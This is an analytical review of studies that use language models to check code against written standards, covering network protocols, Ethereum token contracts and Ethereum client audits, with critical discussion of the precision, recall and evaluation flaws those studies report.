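For comparison, the researchers gave GitHub Copilot, a commercial programming assistant, the same RFC sections and told it to report only bugs it was certain of.

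| Checker | Reports | Reports examined | Precision | Distinct bugs found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RFCAudit with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 83 | 83 | 81.9% | 47 |
| Copilot with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 215 | 215 | 36.3% | 37 |
| Copilot with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 538 | 166 | 19.9% | 26 |
| Copilot with GPT-4o | 1,315 | 166 | 11.4% | 16 |

The same model was about four times as precise in RFCAudit as in Copilot. The bug counts in the last two rows are too low to compare fairly with the others because the researchers checked only a sample of those reports. If 11.4% of all GPT-4o's reports were correct, it would have produced about 150 correct reports, more than twice as many as RFCAudit, and more than 1,100 false alarms.

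Nobody knows how many bugs the six programs contain, so RFCAudit's recall is unknown, but it missed at least three known bugs. It found two known bugs in one protocol, while Copilot with Claude 3.7 Sonnet found three. In another protocol it found none, while a version of RFCAudit that couldn't fetch more code found two.

Much of the precision comes from the review in step 4. Without it, precision fell to 35.7%, while the number of distinct bugs found fell only from 47 to 44. CASCADE's filter, by contrast, also removed most of the real mismatches.

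### Two bugs traced from the standard to the code

Babel is a protocol that routers use to tell their neighbours which destinations they can reach. A router may use a route only if it is "feasible", which rules out routes that could send traffic round in a loop. Section 3.8.2.1 of RFC 8966 covers a router that has lost every feasible route to a destination but still has an unfeasible one that hasn't expired. The router must then send a "sequence number request", which prompts a neighbour to announce the route again and may make it usable. In outline, FRRouting's code did this:

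```
function route_lost(destination):
    route = find_best_route(destination, feasible routes only)
    if route exists:
        switch to route
    else:
        send an update to the neighbours
```

The detection agent started with `route_lost` because its description said that it handles the loss of a route. This function alone didn't show what the search covered or what the update contained, so the agent fetched the other two functions, one of them from a different file. They showed that the search ignored unfeasible routes and that this part of the code never sent the request. A router could therefore stay cut off from a destination it might have reached again. FRRouting's developers accepted a fix that looks for an unexpired unfeasible route and sends the request if it finds one.

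In another case, the code added a check that the standard doesn't allow. Routers use the BFD protocol to detect quickly when the connection between them fails. RFC 5880 requires a router to match an incoming message to a session by an identifying number alone, but FRRouting also checked the sender's address. The extra check could make a router reject valid messages after a neighbour's address changed, and the developers accepted a patch that removed it. A reviewer who hadn't read the RFC might have approved of the check as a precaution.

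### TCP code that had not followed updates

Code written for an old version of a standard may not follow later revisions. TCP, the protocol that carries much of the internet's traffic, dates from 1981, and later RFCs added defences against attacks that its designers had not considered. In *Uncovering Gaps Between RFC Updates and TCP/IP Implementations*, Wu, Feng and colleagues (2025) checked whether operating systems had adopted these changes.

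The researchers arranged eight RFCs into four chains of updates. One chain covers a TCP connection's initial sequence number, which an attacker should not be able to guess. RFC 1948 proposed deriving it partly from a secret key, and RFC 6528 later revised the method.

A model extracts the functions that each RFC describes and links them to the operating system's code. For each update, the tool retrieves the related code. The model then describes in plain language what implementing the update would involve, guided by similar examples, and compares the code with that description.

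The model did better when it was asked only about what a new standard changed. When Wu and colleagues asked about RFC 5925, a newer method of authenticating messages, on its own, the model answered "unknown" for Linux 6.9 in four of five trials. When the tool presented it as an update to the older method, the model correctly identified it as implemented in Linux.

The main test paired each of the eight RFCs with each of seven operating system versions, drawn from Linux, Android, FreeBSD, NetBSD and OpenBSD. The researchers themselves judged that the code did not meet the standard in 18 of the 56 pairs. GPT-4o found 15 of these and raised two false alarms. DeepSeek-R1, an open model that reasons before it answers, found 17 and also raised two false alarms, at a total cost of $4.28.

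The smaller GPT-4o mini also found 17 of the 18, but its precision was 53.2%. When it received the whole RFC and all the source code instead of the parts the tool selected, its recall stayed the same and its precision fell to 37.8%.

The 15 findings are less serious than they sound. In six, a system doesn't support the authentication method in RFC 5925. That method is optional, so leaving it out is a mismatch only if the project had promised to support it. Three others concern versions of Linux from 2011 and 2012 that are older than the RFC they supposedly violate, so their programmers had not failed to follow a published standard, though nobody should rely on such old versions for security.

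In four of the findings, including one of those three, the reported problem is that a system never replaces the secret key it uses to generate its starting numbers. Wu and colleagues call this replacement mandatory in one place and recommended in another. If it is only recommended, a system that keeps its key has not necessarily violated the standard.

Linux 6.9 also keeps the key it creates at startup, while FreeBSD 13.3 replaces its key from time to time. But GPT-4o classified Linux 6.9 as compliant with RFC 6528. It did the same for Android 4.19, which the researchers say also does not replace its key. They suspect that function names mentioning the starting number misled the model. GPT-4o identified the feature but missed a detail of how it should work.

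Wu and colleagues report no confirmation from the developers of any of these systems, so their results are weaker evidence than the FRRouting bugs, which the project's maintainers agreed to fix.

### Token contracts and Ethereum's standards

Ethereum has standards for smart contracts, called ERCs ("Ethereum Request for Comments"). ERC-20 covers interchangeable tokens, such as digital currencies, and ERC-721 covers unique ones, such as tickets or works of art. ERC-1155 covers contracts that manage both. Each standard lists the functions a contract must offer and how they should behave, so that any wallet or exchange can handle any token that follows it.

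Two tools check contracts against these standards, and they divide the work between model and program differently. In *AuditGPT* (Xia, Shao and colleagues, 2024), the model decides whether the code follows the rules. GPT-4 Turbo first extracts the rules for each function. The tool then shows it each function separately, with the code that the function uses, and asks about one rule at a time. The model extracted 212 of the 222 rules that the researchers had found by hand in four standards, and it added four that don't exist. The researchers corrected these errors before the test.

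*SymGPT* (Xia, He and colleagues, 2025) gives GPT-5 only the standard, not the contracts. GPT-5 extracts the rules and translates them into a small formal language. An ordinary program then fits each rule to a particular contract and uses symbolic execution to search for a case that breaks the rule.

One of the contracts they checked sells tickets as ERC-721 tokens. Its developers wanted only a sales platform, and not the owners themselves, to be able to transfer tickets. In plain words, the translated rule was:

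```
if the caller does not own the ticket
and the caller has no approval for this ticket
and the caller may not manage all of the owner's tickets
then transferFrom must fail
```

The standard doesn't specify where a contract should store these permissions, but it names the functions that report them. SymGPT analyzes those functions to find where this contract stores them. Symbolic execution then showed that a caller with none of the three permissions could take a ticket that its owner had put up for sale. The contract checked that the ticket was for sale and that the caller wasn't its owner, but not that the caller was the platform.

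Both groups of researchers ran their tool on a random sample of published contracts and checked every report by hand.

| | AuditGPT | SymGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-5 |
| Verdict from | The model | Symbolic execution |
| Contracts | 200 | 4,000 |
| Real violations reported | 279 | 5,783 |
| False alarms | 15 | 122 |
| Precision | 94.9% | 97.9% |
| Violations that could cost users money | 4 | 1,375 |

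Neither sample shows how many violations the tools missed. For SymGPT, the researchers manually searched the 50 contracts with the most reports from the tool and found 254 violations, all of which it had reported. This gives little evidence about contracts in which the tool found nothing.

Both tools also did better than human auditors on contracts from a public auditing service. On 30 of these, AuditGPT found 139 of 142 known violations with 3 false alarms, while the auditors found 73 with 12 false alarms. Ten of the auditors' false alarms arose because they mistakenly believed that ERC-20 requires `transferFrom`, which moves tokens on someone else's behalf, to check the owner's balance.

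The researchers also estimate that the tools cost thousands of times less than the auditors. They counted all the time between a request and the final review as paid work, using a rate that the AuditGPT paper based on the price of a single audit. The auditors were also looking for other kinds of flaws.

### A verdict from the model or from a program

In their SymGPT study, Xia and colleagues also tested giving GPT-5 more of the work, using 40 contracts with 159 known violations.

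| Method | Violations found | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 compares the English rule with the code | 152 | 266 | 36% |
| GPT-5 compares the formal rule with the code | 150 | 430 | 26% |
| GPT-5 writes the logical conditions for symbolic execution | 108 | 404 | 21% |
| SymGPT | 157 | 1 | 99% |

GPT-5 found nearly as many violations as SymGPT when it compared the English rules directly with the code. SymGPT's program analysis helped mainly by removing nearly all the false alarms. Giving GPT-5 the formal version of the rules made its judgement worse, so formalizing the rules helps only because a program can then check them.

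Extracting the rules first also makes the model's mistakes easier to handle. GPT-5 found all 132 rules in the three standards, but it also produced six that were not there. SymGPT removed all six because it ignores any rule that every contract breaks. A model that judges each contract separately can make a new mistake each time. Extraction is also cheap. The 4,000 contracts needed only 234 GPT-5 queries, which cost $5.49. Replacing GPT-5 with the older GPT-4 gave the same results on the 40 contracts.

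However, SymGPT can check only what its formal language can express. It can't check the 24 rules about the values that functions must return, such as the rule that a balance function must return the right balance. Nine of those rules are among the 36 whose violation could cost users money. The approach suits these standards particularly well because 106 of the 132 rules concern a single function. Requirements like Babel's, which depend on several functions and on what a router has received from its neighbours, would be much harder to express in such a small language.

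AuditGPT's results suggest that a model can also give the verdict without raising hundreds of false alarms. It raised only three on its 30 audited contracts, even though it used an older model than GPT-5. Many rules apply only under some condition, such as "if tokens move, record the transfer". When the tool asked about such a rule in one question, GPT-4 Turbo often reported a violation in code that moved no tokens. AuditGPT therefore asks first whether the condition occurs and then whether the action follows. Without this split, the tool raised 182 false alarms.

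The SymGPT comparison doesn't include AuditGPT, and the GPT-5 rows in the table used simpler questions, so the gap between the two approaches may be smaller than it appears in the table. At the other extreme, *SC-Bench*, a dataset made up mostly of planted ERC violations, reports that GPT-4 found only 0.9% of them when given whole contracts and the rules. It recognised only 22.9% even when pointed to the right rule and piece of code.

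SymGPT also found all 58 violations in contracts for two newer standards, with no false alarms. The researchers had planted 57 of them by deleting code that the standards require, and a missing check is probably easier to find than one that is present but subtly wrong.

### Real violations that harm nobody

Most of the violations these tools find are real but minor. SymGPT found 5,783 violations, and in 3,611 of them the contract refuses to transfer zero tokens. ERC-20 requires a contract to treat such a transfer like any other. Users lose no tokens when a contract refuses, but the refusal could disrupt a program that sends payments in bulk and occasionally includes an amount of zero. Another 672 violations are failures to declare events, the log entries that wallets and other programs use to follow a contract's activity.

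Of the 1,375 violations that could cost users money, 1,266 involve the same fault in `transferFrom`. These contracts check whether the caller's allowance, the number of the owner's tokens that the caller may spend, equals the largest possible number. They don't check whether it covers the transfer, and they don't reduce it afterwards. According to the SymGPT paper, this lets someone drain another person's account.

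That description resembles a deliberate convention in OpenZeppelin, a widely used library of contract code, which treats the largest possible allowance as unlimited permission and leaves it unchanged after each transfer. If some of the 1,266 contracts follow this convention, they would expose only owners who had granted unlimited permission. The researchers did not check this by running the attacks. Even if all 1,266 are dangerous, so many identical faults probably come from copied code rather than separate mistakes.

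Without this group, 109 violations that could cost users money remain among the 4,000 contracts. The tool's 122 false alarms were also all reports of such violations, so fewer than half of the remaining serious reports were correct. Most of the false alarms occurred because the required check was in another contract whose code the tool didn't have.

Xia and colleagues sometimes considered harm when deciding what counts as a violation. SymGPT reported one contract for skipping the permission check when owners moved their own tokens through `transferFrom`, but the researchers counted this report as a false alarm because nobody could exploit the omission. By that reasoning, the 3,611 reported refusals to transfer zero tokens might also be false alarms, which would lower the tool's precision to about 37%.

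Sorting the reports by the strength of the standard's wording would not solve the problem, because ERC-20 words a rule about empty transfers more strongly than the rule that prevents theft. A contract MUST treat a transfer of zero tokens as normal, but `transferFrom` only "SHOULD throw unless the _from account has deliberately authorized the sender", where "throw" means fail. A tool that ranked its reports by Bradner's definitions of "must" and "should" would put thousands of reports of refused empty transfers above a report of a contract that lets anyone take its users' tokens. AuditGPT treats the two words alike when it extracts rules, and Xia and colleagues rate each rule by what an attacker could gain from a violation.

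## Ethereum clients checked against the protocol specification

A written specification also defines Ethereum itself, and no single program is the official version. Network participants run *clients*, programs that check new blocks and keep a copy of the blockchain. An execution client processes transactions and runs smart contracts, while a consensus client coordinates with the rest of the network to decide which blocks to accept. Independent teams have written several of each kind, in languages including Go, Rust, Nim, TypeScript, Java and C#.

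This variety limits the damage that one team's mistake can do. In December 2025, a fault overloaded nearly all the computers running Prysm, one of the consensus clients. Coinlive, citing the Prysm team's analysis, reported that the network lost 248 blocks and that participation by validators (who propose and vote on blocks) fell as low as 75%. Ethereum needs about two-thirds of its validators to agree before a block becomes final, and those running other clients were enough to meet that threshold.

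Testers can also compare the clients' responses to the same input, a method called differential testing. The Ethereum Foundation's *Fusaka (EIP-7607) Retrospective*, a list of bugs connected with a 2025 upgrade, includes a case in which Prysm's check of a cryptographic proof gave a different result from the other clients' checks. But differential testing misses mistakes that all the clients share, which can happen when every team misreads an ambiguous sentence in the same way.

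The system in *SPECA* (Kamba and Sannai, 2026) uses a language model to turn the specification into a list of properties, then checks every client against that list. RFCAudit, by contrast, checks one program at a time. SPECA can report a violation even if every client has it.

### The Fusaka audit contest

Fusaka, a 2025 Ethereum upgrade, changed how clients handle *blobs*, large packages of data that other blockchains store on Ethereum for a limited time. A client can now download samples from other computers on the network instead of every blob, and it checks a cryptographic proof for each sample.

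Before the upgrade took effect, the Ethereum Foundation held a four-week public audit contest on the platform Sherlock, announced in *Fusaka $2,000,000 Audit Contest!* (2025). The full $2 million was available only if somebody found a critical flaw, and nobody did. According to Sherlock, the contest attracted more than 510 participants, whose findings unlocked $500,000.

The Ethereum Foundation's *Ethereum Fusaka Audit Competition* based severity on the share of the network an attacker could damage. A flaw had to threaten more than 33% of the network to be rated high, but only 0.01% to be rated low. A flaw found only in the client Grandine, which ran about 0.02% of the network, could therefore hardly be rated above low. An "informational" finding posed no direct security risk and counted only if the client's developers changed something because of it. Every submission needed a working demonstration,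 and flaws that were already public didn't count.

Kamba and Sannai count 101 of the participants' 366 submissions as valid, including five rated high severity, two medium and eight low. Both SPECA papers use these 15 rated issues. Sherlock's own summary lists 99 valid findings, four of them high severity. Neither paper explains the difference.

### SPECA's live entry

Kamba and Sannai entered an early version of SPECA in the contest. The system extracted requirements from the specification, matched them to code in the 11 clients and checked whether the code met them. A person spent about ten minutes checking each report, and another half an hour preparing each one that seemed worth submitting. The 54 submissions had already passed this human review.

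The judges accepted 17 of them, or 31.5%. The acceptance rate for the whole contest was 27.6%, so SPECA had only about two more submissions accepted than it would have had at that rate. Sixteen of the 17 were informational and one was low severity. SPECA found none of the seven high- or medium-severity issues.

Eleven of the 17 valid findings were in Nimbus, Grandine and Erigon, each of which ran 6% or less of its layer of the network (consensus or execution). SPECA produced no valid findings in Lighthouse or Geth, the most widely used consensus and execution clients. Severity depended on a client's share of the network, so some findings may have been rated lower because they were in less widely used clients.

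Kamba and Sannai sorted the 37 rejected submissions by their main problem:

| Reason for rejection | Submissions |
|---|---|
| Wrong threat model | 21 |
| Already known or already reported | 8 |
| Faulty analysis | 5 |
| Not specific to Fusaka | 3 |

The 21 threat-model errors mostly concerned the connection between the two kinds of client. A consensus client relies on an execution client to check whether a block's transactions are valid. SPECA's instructions treated the results as possibly controlled by an attacker, so SPECA reported places where the consensus client accepted them without checking them. The contest treated the execution client as trusted. The same person normally runs both programs, so an attacker who controls one has usually already broken into that person's system.

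Such a report can be useless even if it describes the code accurately, because nobody within the contest's threat model could exploit the behavior. If SPECA had started with the right assumption and not made these 21 submissions, about half of its remaining 33 would have been valid. A more capable model given the same wrong assumption might have made the same reports.

The mistake was easy to make because the competition rules do not list which components to trust. They define serious attacks largely by what someone could do with a single network message or transaction, so a careful reader might have inferred that a dishonest execution client was not a concern.

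Many of the eight submissions that were already known or reported probably described real flaws. The Ethereum Foundation's *Fusaka auditor guide* warned participants that known issues were scattered across many places. Counting all eight as correct would raise SPECA's precision from 31.5% to 46%.

SPECA missed seven high- and medium-severity issues. Kamba and Sannai attribute four of them to details or unstated assumptions in the specification, such as exactly which data a client must use to label a cached result. Two others depended on timing, and one was in a library outside the clients' own code. The researchers expect more detailed checklists and a scan of outside libraries to help with five of the seven, but consider the timing problems a limit of the models of the time.

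### Mistakes that several clients share

SPECA made 13 of its 17 valid findings by reusing earlier ones. When it found a flaw in one client, it described the flaw in general terms and looked for corresponding code in the others. In one case, a limit that one client failed to apply led to three more findings elsewhere. Of the remaining four valid findings, three came from direct checks against the specification and one came from generated tests.

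Kamba and Sannai take this as a sign that teams tend to misread the same passages. They also suggest a newer cause. If programmers on different teams use the same few language models to write code, the models may introduce the same bugs into all the clients.

The contest offers no evidence for this second explanation, because Kamba and Sannai did not measure how much of the clients' code was AI-written or whether that code contained more of the shared flaws. They also cite a 1986 study by Knight and Leveson, decades before programmers had AI assistants, in which programs written independently from one specification often failed in the same cases.

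The figure of 13 out of 17 is also weaker evidence for shared misreadings than it seems. The paper doesn't report how many submissions came from each method, so cross-checking may have produced most of the valid findings because it produced most of the submissions. And a flaw shared by several clients may not be shared by all of them. If even one client implements the rule correctly, differential testing can still reveal the disagreement, given the right input.

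*Beyond Code Reasoning* (Kamba, Murakami and Sannai, 2026) describes a later run of SPECA in which one property requires clients to take their blob settings from the official schedule when an upgrade takes effect. Lighthouse, Prysm and Grandine used their own default settings instead, while Nimbus followed the schedule. Checking the property exposed all three mismatches, but comparing each of the three clients with Nimbus could also have exposed them.

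If the hypothesis about AI-written code is right, the same problem also affects checkers. A model that misreads a sentence when writing a client may misread it again when deriving a property from it. CASCADE had a similar weakness because one model wrote both the tests and the new code.

### The rerun after the contest

Kamba and Sannai first tested an improved version of SPECA on the 11 consensus-client issues rated low or above. It found three, including two of the three high-severity issues. They say this placed it above 49 of 51 human auditors. But the auditors worked during a live contest, without knowing what others would find, while SPECA ran afterwards under different conditions. The later paper says that confidentiality rules out direct comparisons with individual participants.

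That later paper reports a larger rerun on seven clients and three libraries. These ten programs contained all 15 rated issues, and the rerun left out four of the contest's clients (Geth, Besu, Erigon and Teku). The researchers may have chosen the programs because they contained known issues. If so, SPECA's precision would probably be lower on the full set, since the four omitted clients had no rated issues to find but could still produce false alarms.

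The published system has six stages:

1. It collects the specification documents.
2. It breaks each document into a diagram of steps and notes the invariants that the text requires.
3. It derives properties from these invariants, the contest's scope and general lists of threats and common weaknesses.
4. It links each property to the code that should enforce it.
5. A model tries to argue that the property holds. It divides the property into smaller claims and looks for code that supports each one. If it finds a gap, it considers whether an attacker could make use of it.
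6. A review removes reports about code that never runs, reports that depend on a trusted source misbehaving, and reports outside the contest's scope.

The first three stages run once for the whole specification, and the other three run separately for each program. The researchers used Claude Opus for the first three stages and Claude Sonnet for the rest.

No proof tool checks the informal argument in stage 5, so the model can overlook a step or misread the code. The researchers adopted this approach because simply asking the model to find bugs produced 88% false alarms in early trials. Having to argue for one property gave the model less room to speculate.

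The researchers use contest issue 376 to explain why some mismatches are hard to see in the code alone. Each Ethereum block contains a random number, `prev_randao`, that smart contracts can read, for instance to choose the winner of a lottery. The consensus client keeps its own record of the network's random number, `randao_mix`. In outline, the specification requires:

```
function process_execution_payload(state, payload):
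    require payload.prev_randao == current randao_mix in state
    ...
```

A client might check that each value has the right form but not that the values are equal, as the specification requires. The block's proposer could then supply a number that doesn't match, and this client would accept a block that other clients reject. Each value looks fine on its own, so a reader has to know the requirement to notice the bug. SPECA can state the requirement as a property and check whether every path through the code compares the values.

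This example illustrates the method well, but it may not describe the actual flaw in issue 376. The first paper describes that issue as Grandine accepting blocks with forged evidence that their data was available, and attributes SPECA's failure to find it to the way the code handled a returned value.

The papers agree about issue 40, which was rated high. Since Fusaka, clients must look up a block's proposer in a list prepared in advance, but one client still calculated it with the old method. Its code was correct under the previous rules, much like the TCP code that had not followed later RFCs.

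The rerun recovered 8 of the 15 rated issues with properties that SPECA had generated itself. After the researchers added seven properties written by hand, it recovered all 15. The model evaluated 647 combinations of property and program in this fuller version and reported 102 possible flaws, of which the review removed 30. The other 72 were:

| Kamba and colleagues' classification | Reports |
|---|---|
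| Matched one of the 15 rated issues | 19 |
| Real, but informational or of low severity | 18 |
| Fully or partly fixed by the program's developers | 6 |
| Plausible but unconfirmed | 5 |
| False | 24 |

The researchers report a precision of 67%, which counts the five unconfirmed reports as correct. Without them it is 60%. Only 26% of the reports matched an issue the contest rated low or above. A model helped match the reports to contest issues, and two of the researchers then checked the matches by hand.

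Some details of the matching are hard to reconcile. The paper says that 11 of the 15 issues were each caught by two or more properties, and some by as many as four, which would normally require more than 19 matching reports. It also describes issues 11, 169 and 331 as recovered, but none of them is in its list of the 15. They may be duplicate submissions of listed issues, but the paper doesn't say so.

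The model calls cost $400 to $620 in total, or about $27 to $41 for each of the 15 issues and $50 to $78 for each of the eight issues that SPECA found automatically. These figures exclude the work of writing the seven properties and reading the reports. Checking 72 reports at ten minutes each, as in the live contest, would take 12 hours.

### Where the false alarms came from

Of the 102 reports SPECA produced before the final review, 44 were false. According to the paper's abstract, all false alarms trace to three causes, but Kamba and colleagues traced only 16 of the 44 in detail. They don't explain how they chose those 16, so the share of each cause may be different among the other 28.

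| Cause | Traced false alarms | Removed by the review |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong assumption about what to trust | 8 | 4 |
| Misread code | 6 | 4 |
| Misread specification | 2 | 0 |

Wrong assumptions about trust were still the most common problem, even though the researchers had added an explicit threat model after the live contest. Some generated properties treated messages between the two clients as if they came from an attacker. When a property makes this assumption, the model can reason correctly about the code and still produce a false alarm.

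The review can catch some of these reports by checking where the harmful data would come from. It cannot correct a misreading of the specification, because none of its three tests compares the property with the specification's intended meaning. In the misread-code cases, the property could be right, but the model had made a mistake such as overlooking a check in the code.

Of the 30 reports that the review removed, 20 were false, but ten were correct or at least plausible. The review kept every report that matched a rated issue, but the researchers already had this contest's results when they designed it. They had also dropped two earlier tests because those tests removed correct informational reports. The remaining tests would need to be tried on another contest to show whether they are as safe as they appear.

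Trust assumptions, such as "the execution client returns valid block data", were an especially unhelpful kind of property to check. They describe something that the checked program relies on but does not enforce. The researchers' analysis by property type found no correct reports from these properties, though there were only five reports. Stating what a program may trust helps filter reports, but it makes little sense to check the program itself for a guarantee that another program has to provide.

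### Seven properties written by hand

The result of 15 out of 15 depends on when the researchers wrote the seven additional properties. Kamba and colleagues don't say that the people who wrote them were unaware of the contest results, and several facts suggest the opposite. The rerun took place after the contest, and Kamba and Sannai had already published a list of issues that an earlier version had missed. The subjects of the new properties closely resemble entries on that list:

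| Subject of the hand-written properties | Issue missed in the earlier rerun |
|---|---|
| A special value in elliptic-curve arithmetic | A library used by Lighthouse mishandled this value |
| Limits on the data a computer must store and share | Another computer could overload Nimbus by announcing too large a number |
| Complete labels for stored results | Prysm wrongly reused the result of an earlier check |
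| Refreshing information after an upgrade | Nimbus kept outdated information about itself |

The automatic properties missed seven issues, and the seven new properties found exactly those seven, which also fits this explanation. The researchers almost certainly knew about those issues when they wrote the new properties.

The full score is therefore evidence that the later stages can recognise a flaw when someone supplies the right property. This is useful because an engineer who knows the protocol can write a property once and apply it to many clients. But the score doesn't show that the engineer would have thought of these seven properties before anyone had found the flaws. The hint about hooks that helped GPT-5 with infiniFi also depended on known answers.

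Even the eight automatic recoveries may overstate what SPECA would find in a new contest. Its stage 5 instructions include a reminder that labels for stored results must cover all the relevant data, and the first paper had listed this kind of mistake among the flaws the live entry missed. The rest of the system also changed in response to that entry. The best test would be a new contest, with the properties and instructions fixed before anyone submits a finding.

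SPECA's *Reproducing RQ1* makes that kind of test easier to evaluate. It explains how to recalculate the published scores from saved results without paying for new model calls, and how to apply the same scoring to other contests. Recalculating can reveal mistakes in matching or counting, but it can't remove the influence of known answers on the properties.

### Whether the code alone would have been enough

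Kamba and colleagues argue that SPECA succeeds because it starts from the specification. After the rerun, they reviewed the 15 properties that had detected the rated issues and judged that each depended on information found in the specification but not in the code. This was the team's own judgement, and nobody tested it by giving the same model only the code.

Their paper's introduction describes the 15 issues as "all recognizable as local code defects", which is hard to reconcile with the later claim that none could be inferred from the code. The first paper also says some issues were missed because finding them required knowledge of particular clients that the specification alone could not provide.

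Some of the issues seem detectable without much knowledge of Ethereum's rules. An experienced reviewer might object to a program that accepts a number of any size from an untrusted source and then slows down or crashes, or to one that passes on messages with invalid signatures. The specification gives the exact limit or the signature to check, but a missing check can look suspicious without it. Issue 40 supports the researchers' case better, because the old calculation was reasonable until the specification changed.

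Kamba and colleagues compared SPECA with RepoAudit, a code-based tool, on 15 C and C++ projects rather than on the Ethereum clients. The known bugs in those projects were memory errors, for which a written protocol specification matters much less. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, SPECA had a precision of 88.9%, equal to RepoAudit's best published result, which used the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When both tools used DeepSeek R1, RepoAudit's precision was 87.2% and SPECA's was 72.7%.

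SPECA also reported 7 to 18 possible bugs, depending on the model, that were not in RepoAudit's list. The researchers submitted eight fixes to the projects. Outside evidence supported two of the bugs, the projects' maintainers rejected two as false alarms, and four submissions were still open. This is some evidence that SPECA finds bugs that RepoAudit misses, but the tools differ in many ways besides their use of specifications.

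### The cryptographic flaw reported as new

In the rerun, Kamba and colleagues reported a flaw in c-kzg-4844, a cryptographic library that several Ethereum clients use. The flaw appears to have been one of the contest's high-severity issues, although they say that no accepted contest finding covered it.

The flaw was in the check that a sample of data belongs to a particular blob. Each blob has a *commitment*, a short code that fixes its contents. zkSecurity's *Audit of PeerDAS KZG libraries* explains that clients save time by checking samples from several blobs together. The combined check uses a number called a challenge, which is computed from the data using the Fiat–Shamir method. The challenge must depend on all the data being checked, because otherwise somebody could alter the omitted data without changing the challenge.

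The library removed repeated commitments before calculating the challenge. If it received A, A and B, the shortened list would be A and B. The faulty code used the shortened list's length, two, but took the entries from the original list, so it used A and A and left out B.

The second SPECA paper describes this mistake as a discovery that every contest finding had missed. But the first paper's list of contest issues includes number 203, rated high and titled "Weak Fiat-Shamir in c-kzg-4844 verify_cell_kzg_proof_batch". The faulty calculation is in that function. On 8 October, five days before the contest ended, the security company Aikido (2025) published an advisory that also uses the name "Weak Fiat-Shamir" for exactly this mix-up between the two lists.

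The two are therefore almost certainly the same flaw. Issue 203 could have concerned a second weakness in the same calculation, but neither paper mentions one. The second paper also includes issue 203 among the 15 that SPECA recovered, so it seems to count one flaw both as a contest issue and as a discovery that the contest missed. SPECA's live entry found no high-severity issues, so another participant reported this one.

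A careful reader might also notice the flaw without the specification or any knowledge of how the cryptography works, because using the length of one list with the contents of another is a recognisable programming mistake. The specification helps explain why the mistake matters.

The paper also says that "366 human auditors" missed the flaw. The figure is the number of submissions, 54 of which came from SPECA itself. Sherlock counted more than 510 participants. The revised abstract of *Beyond Code Reasoning* correctly refers to 366 submissions but still says that the flaw was not among the accepted findings. The SPECA project's website repeats the claim about 366 auditors.

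If issue 203 is the same flaw, three of the four discoveries remain: reversed logic and a missing check in Lodestar, a wrong network setting and a missing check in Prysm, and an unchecked list access in Nimbus. Developers fixed all three, which is good evidence that they were real. But the paper labels such cases "independently fixed", so the developers probably found them without SPECA's help.

One way to reach the Nimbus bug is through the connection between the consensus and execution clients. The contest treated the execution client as trusted, so a participant's report of the bug through that route might have been rejected for the same reason as 21 of SPECA's submissions.

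## Past smart-contract audits repeated by AI agents

Finished audits are a convenient way to test AI agents. Researchers give the agents the same code without the auditors' report and count how many of the reported bugs they find. Suppose a report lists 10 bugs and an agent returns 12 findings, 4 of which match the report. The agent's recall is 40%, but its precision is unknown because the other 8 findings could be false alarms or bugs that the auditors missed. Somebody would have to check each one.

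This design measures bug-finding in general. Auditors report any flaw that endangers users, whether or not it contradicts a written specification, and an agent can find many flaws from the code alone. The results are evidence about mismatches only when a bug breaks a rule specific to the project. Even then, a missed bug is hard to interpret unless we know whether the agent had a document stating that rule.

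### Eight audits by Dedaub

*AI Smart Contract Audit* (Mansouri, November 2026) describes a test in which the security firm Dedaub had AI agents repeat eight of its past audits. Six of the projects used Solidity, one used Move (a language of the Sui blockchain) and one was for the TON blockchain. They ranged from a few hundred lines of code to more than 12,000, and each original audit had taken two to four people between 4 and 30 working days. The original reports listed 61 serious bugs (those rated medium, high or critical).

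The simplest setup used one short prompt to ask a leading model to audit the code. The most elaborate were pipelines built at Dedaub that map out the project, search for bugs in parallel and try to prove each one before reporting it. The agents got no report or hints. Mansouri mentions only code when describing the setup, so it is unclear whether the agents could read the projects' documentation. A model matched the agents' findings to those in the reports. Dedaub also reviewed each agent's ten most severe findings per audit, checking by hand anything rated medium or above.

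Dedaub ran the test in June 2026 and again about four months later with newer models. The six Solidity audits contained 22 serious bugs, of which the median setup found 23% (about 5) in June and 45% (about 10) in the second run. The share of bugs that at least one agent found rose from 59% to 73%. This combined share is a generous measure, because few customers would run every setup and adding a setup can never lower it.

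The table gives the pooled results of the second run for all eight audits. The TON figures are derived from the totals and the figures for the other two languages.

| Serious bugs | In the auditors' reports | Found by at least one agent |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | 8 | 6 |
| High | 14 | 11 |
| Medium | 39 | 15 |
| Six Solidity audits | 22 | 16 |
| Move audit | 28 | 9 |
| TON audit | 11 | 7 |

The agents found 77% of the critical and high bugs but only 38% of the medium ones. The Move audit may account for some of this difference. It supplied 28 of the 61 bugs, and the agents missed 19 of them. At least 14 of those 19 must have been medium, because only five of the bugs that every agent missed were critical or high. The agents may have struggled as much with an uncommon language or one difficult project as with medium bugs in general. In June they had found only 3 of the Move bugs, and Mansouri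 suspects that the newer models did better because they had more training on such languages.

Most of the improvement between the two runs came from the models. In the second run, a single prompt to a leading model (Dedaub used Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra) beat every pipeline from June. The best pipeline still found 60% of the Solidity bugs, compared with 45% for a single prompt, but Dedaub had rerun that pipeline on only four of the six audits, so the two percentages may not cover the same bugs. The pipeline also cost about $756 per 10,000 lines of code, while a single prompt cost $13 to $22.

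### Bugs missing from the auditors' reports

The agents also found 16 serious bugs that Dedaub's auditors had missed, 2 of them high severity and 14 medium. When only the bugs in the auditors' own reports are counted, the auditors score 100% by definition. Adding the 16 new bugs makes 77 known serious bugs, of which the auditors had found 79% and the agents together 62%. The auditors still found more, even though each project had one small team of auditors and the agents' figure combines the results of many setups. But the gap is much smaller than when only the bugs in the original reports are counted, and there may be other bugs that neither group found.

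Dedaub's figures are less informative about false alarms. Of an agent's ten most severe findings per audit, an average of 4.5 were already in the auditors' report and about 1.1 were serious bugs the auditors had missed. The matches with the auditors' report must include minor findings, because 4.5 per audit over eight audits comes to 36, and all the agents together found only 32 serious bugs.

Mansouri describes the remaining four or so as low-severity or informational, based on the agents' own ratings. Taken literally, this would mean that Dedaub's reviewers never rejected a finding that an agent had rated as serious. That would be very surprising given how often models raised false alarms in other studies, so the averages are a poor measure of precision.

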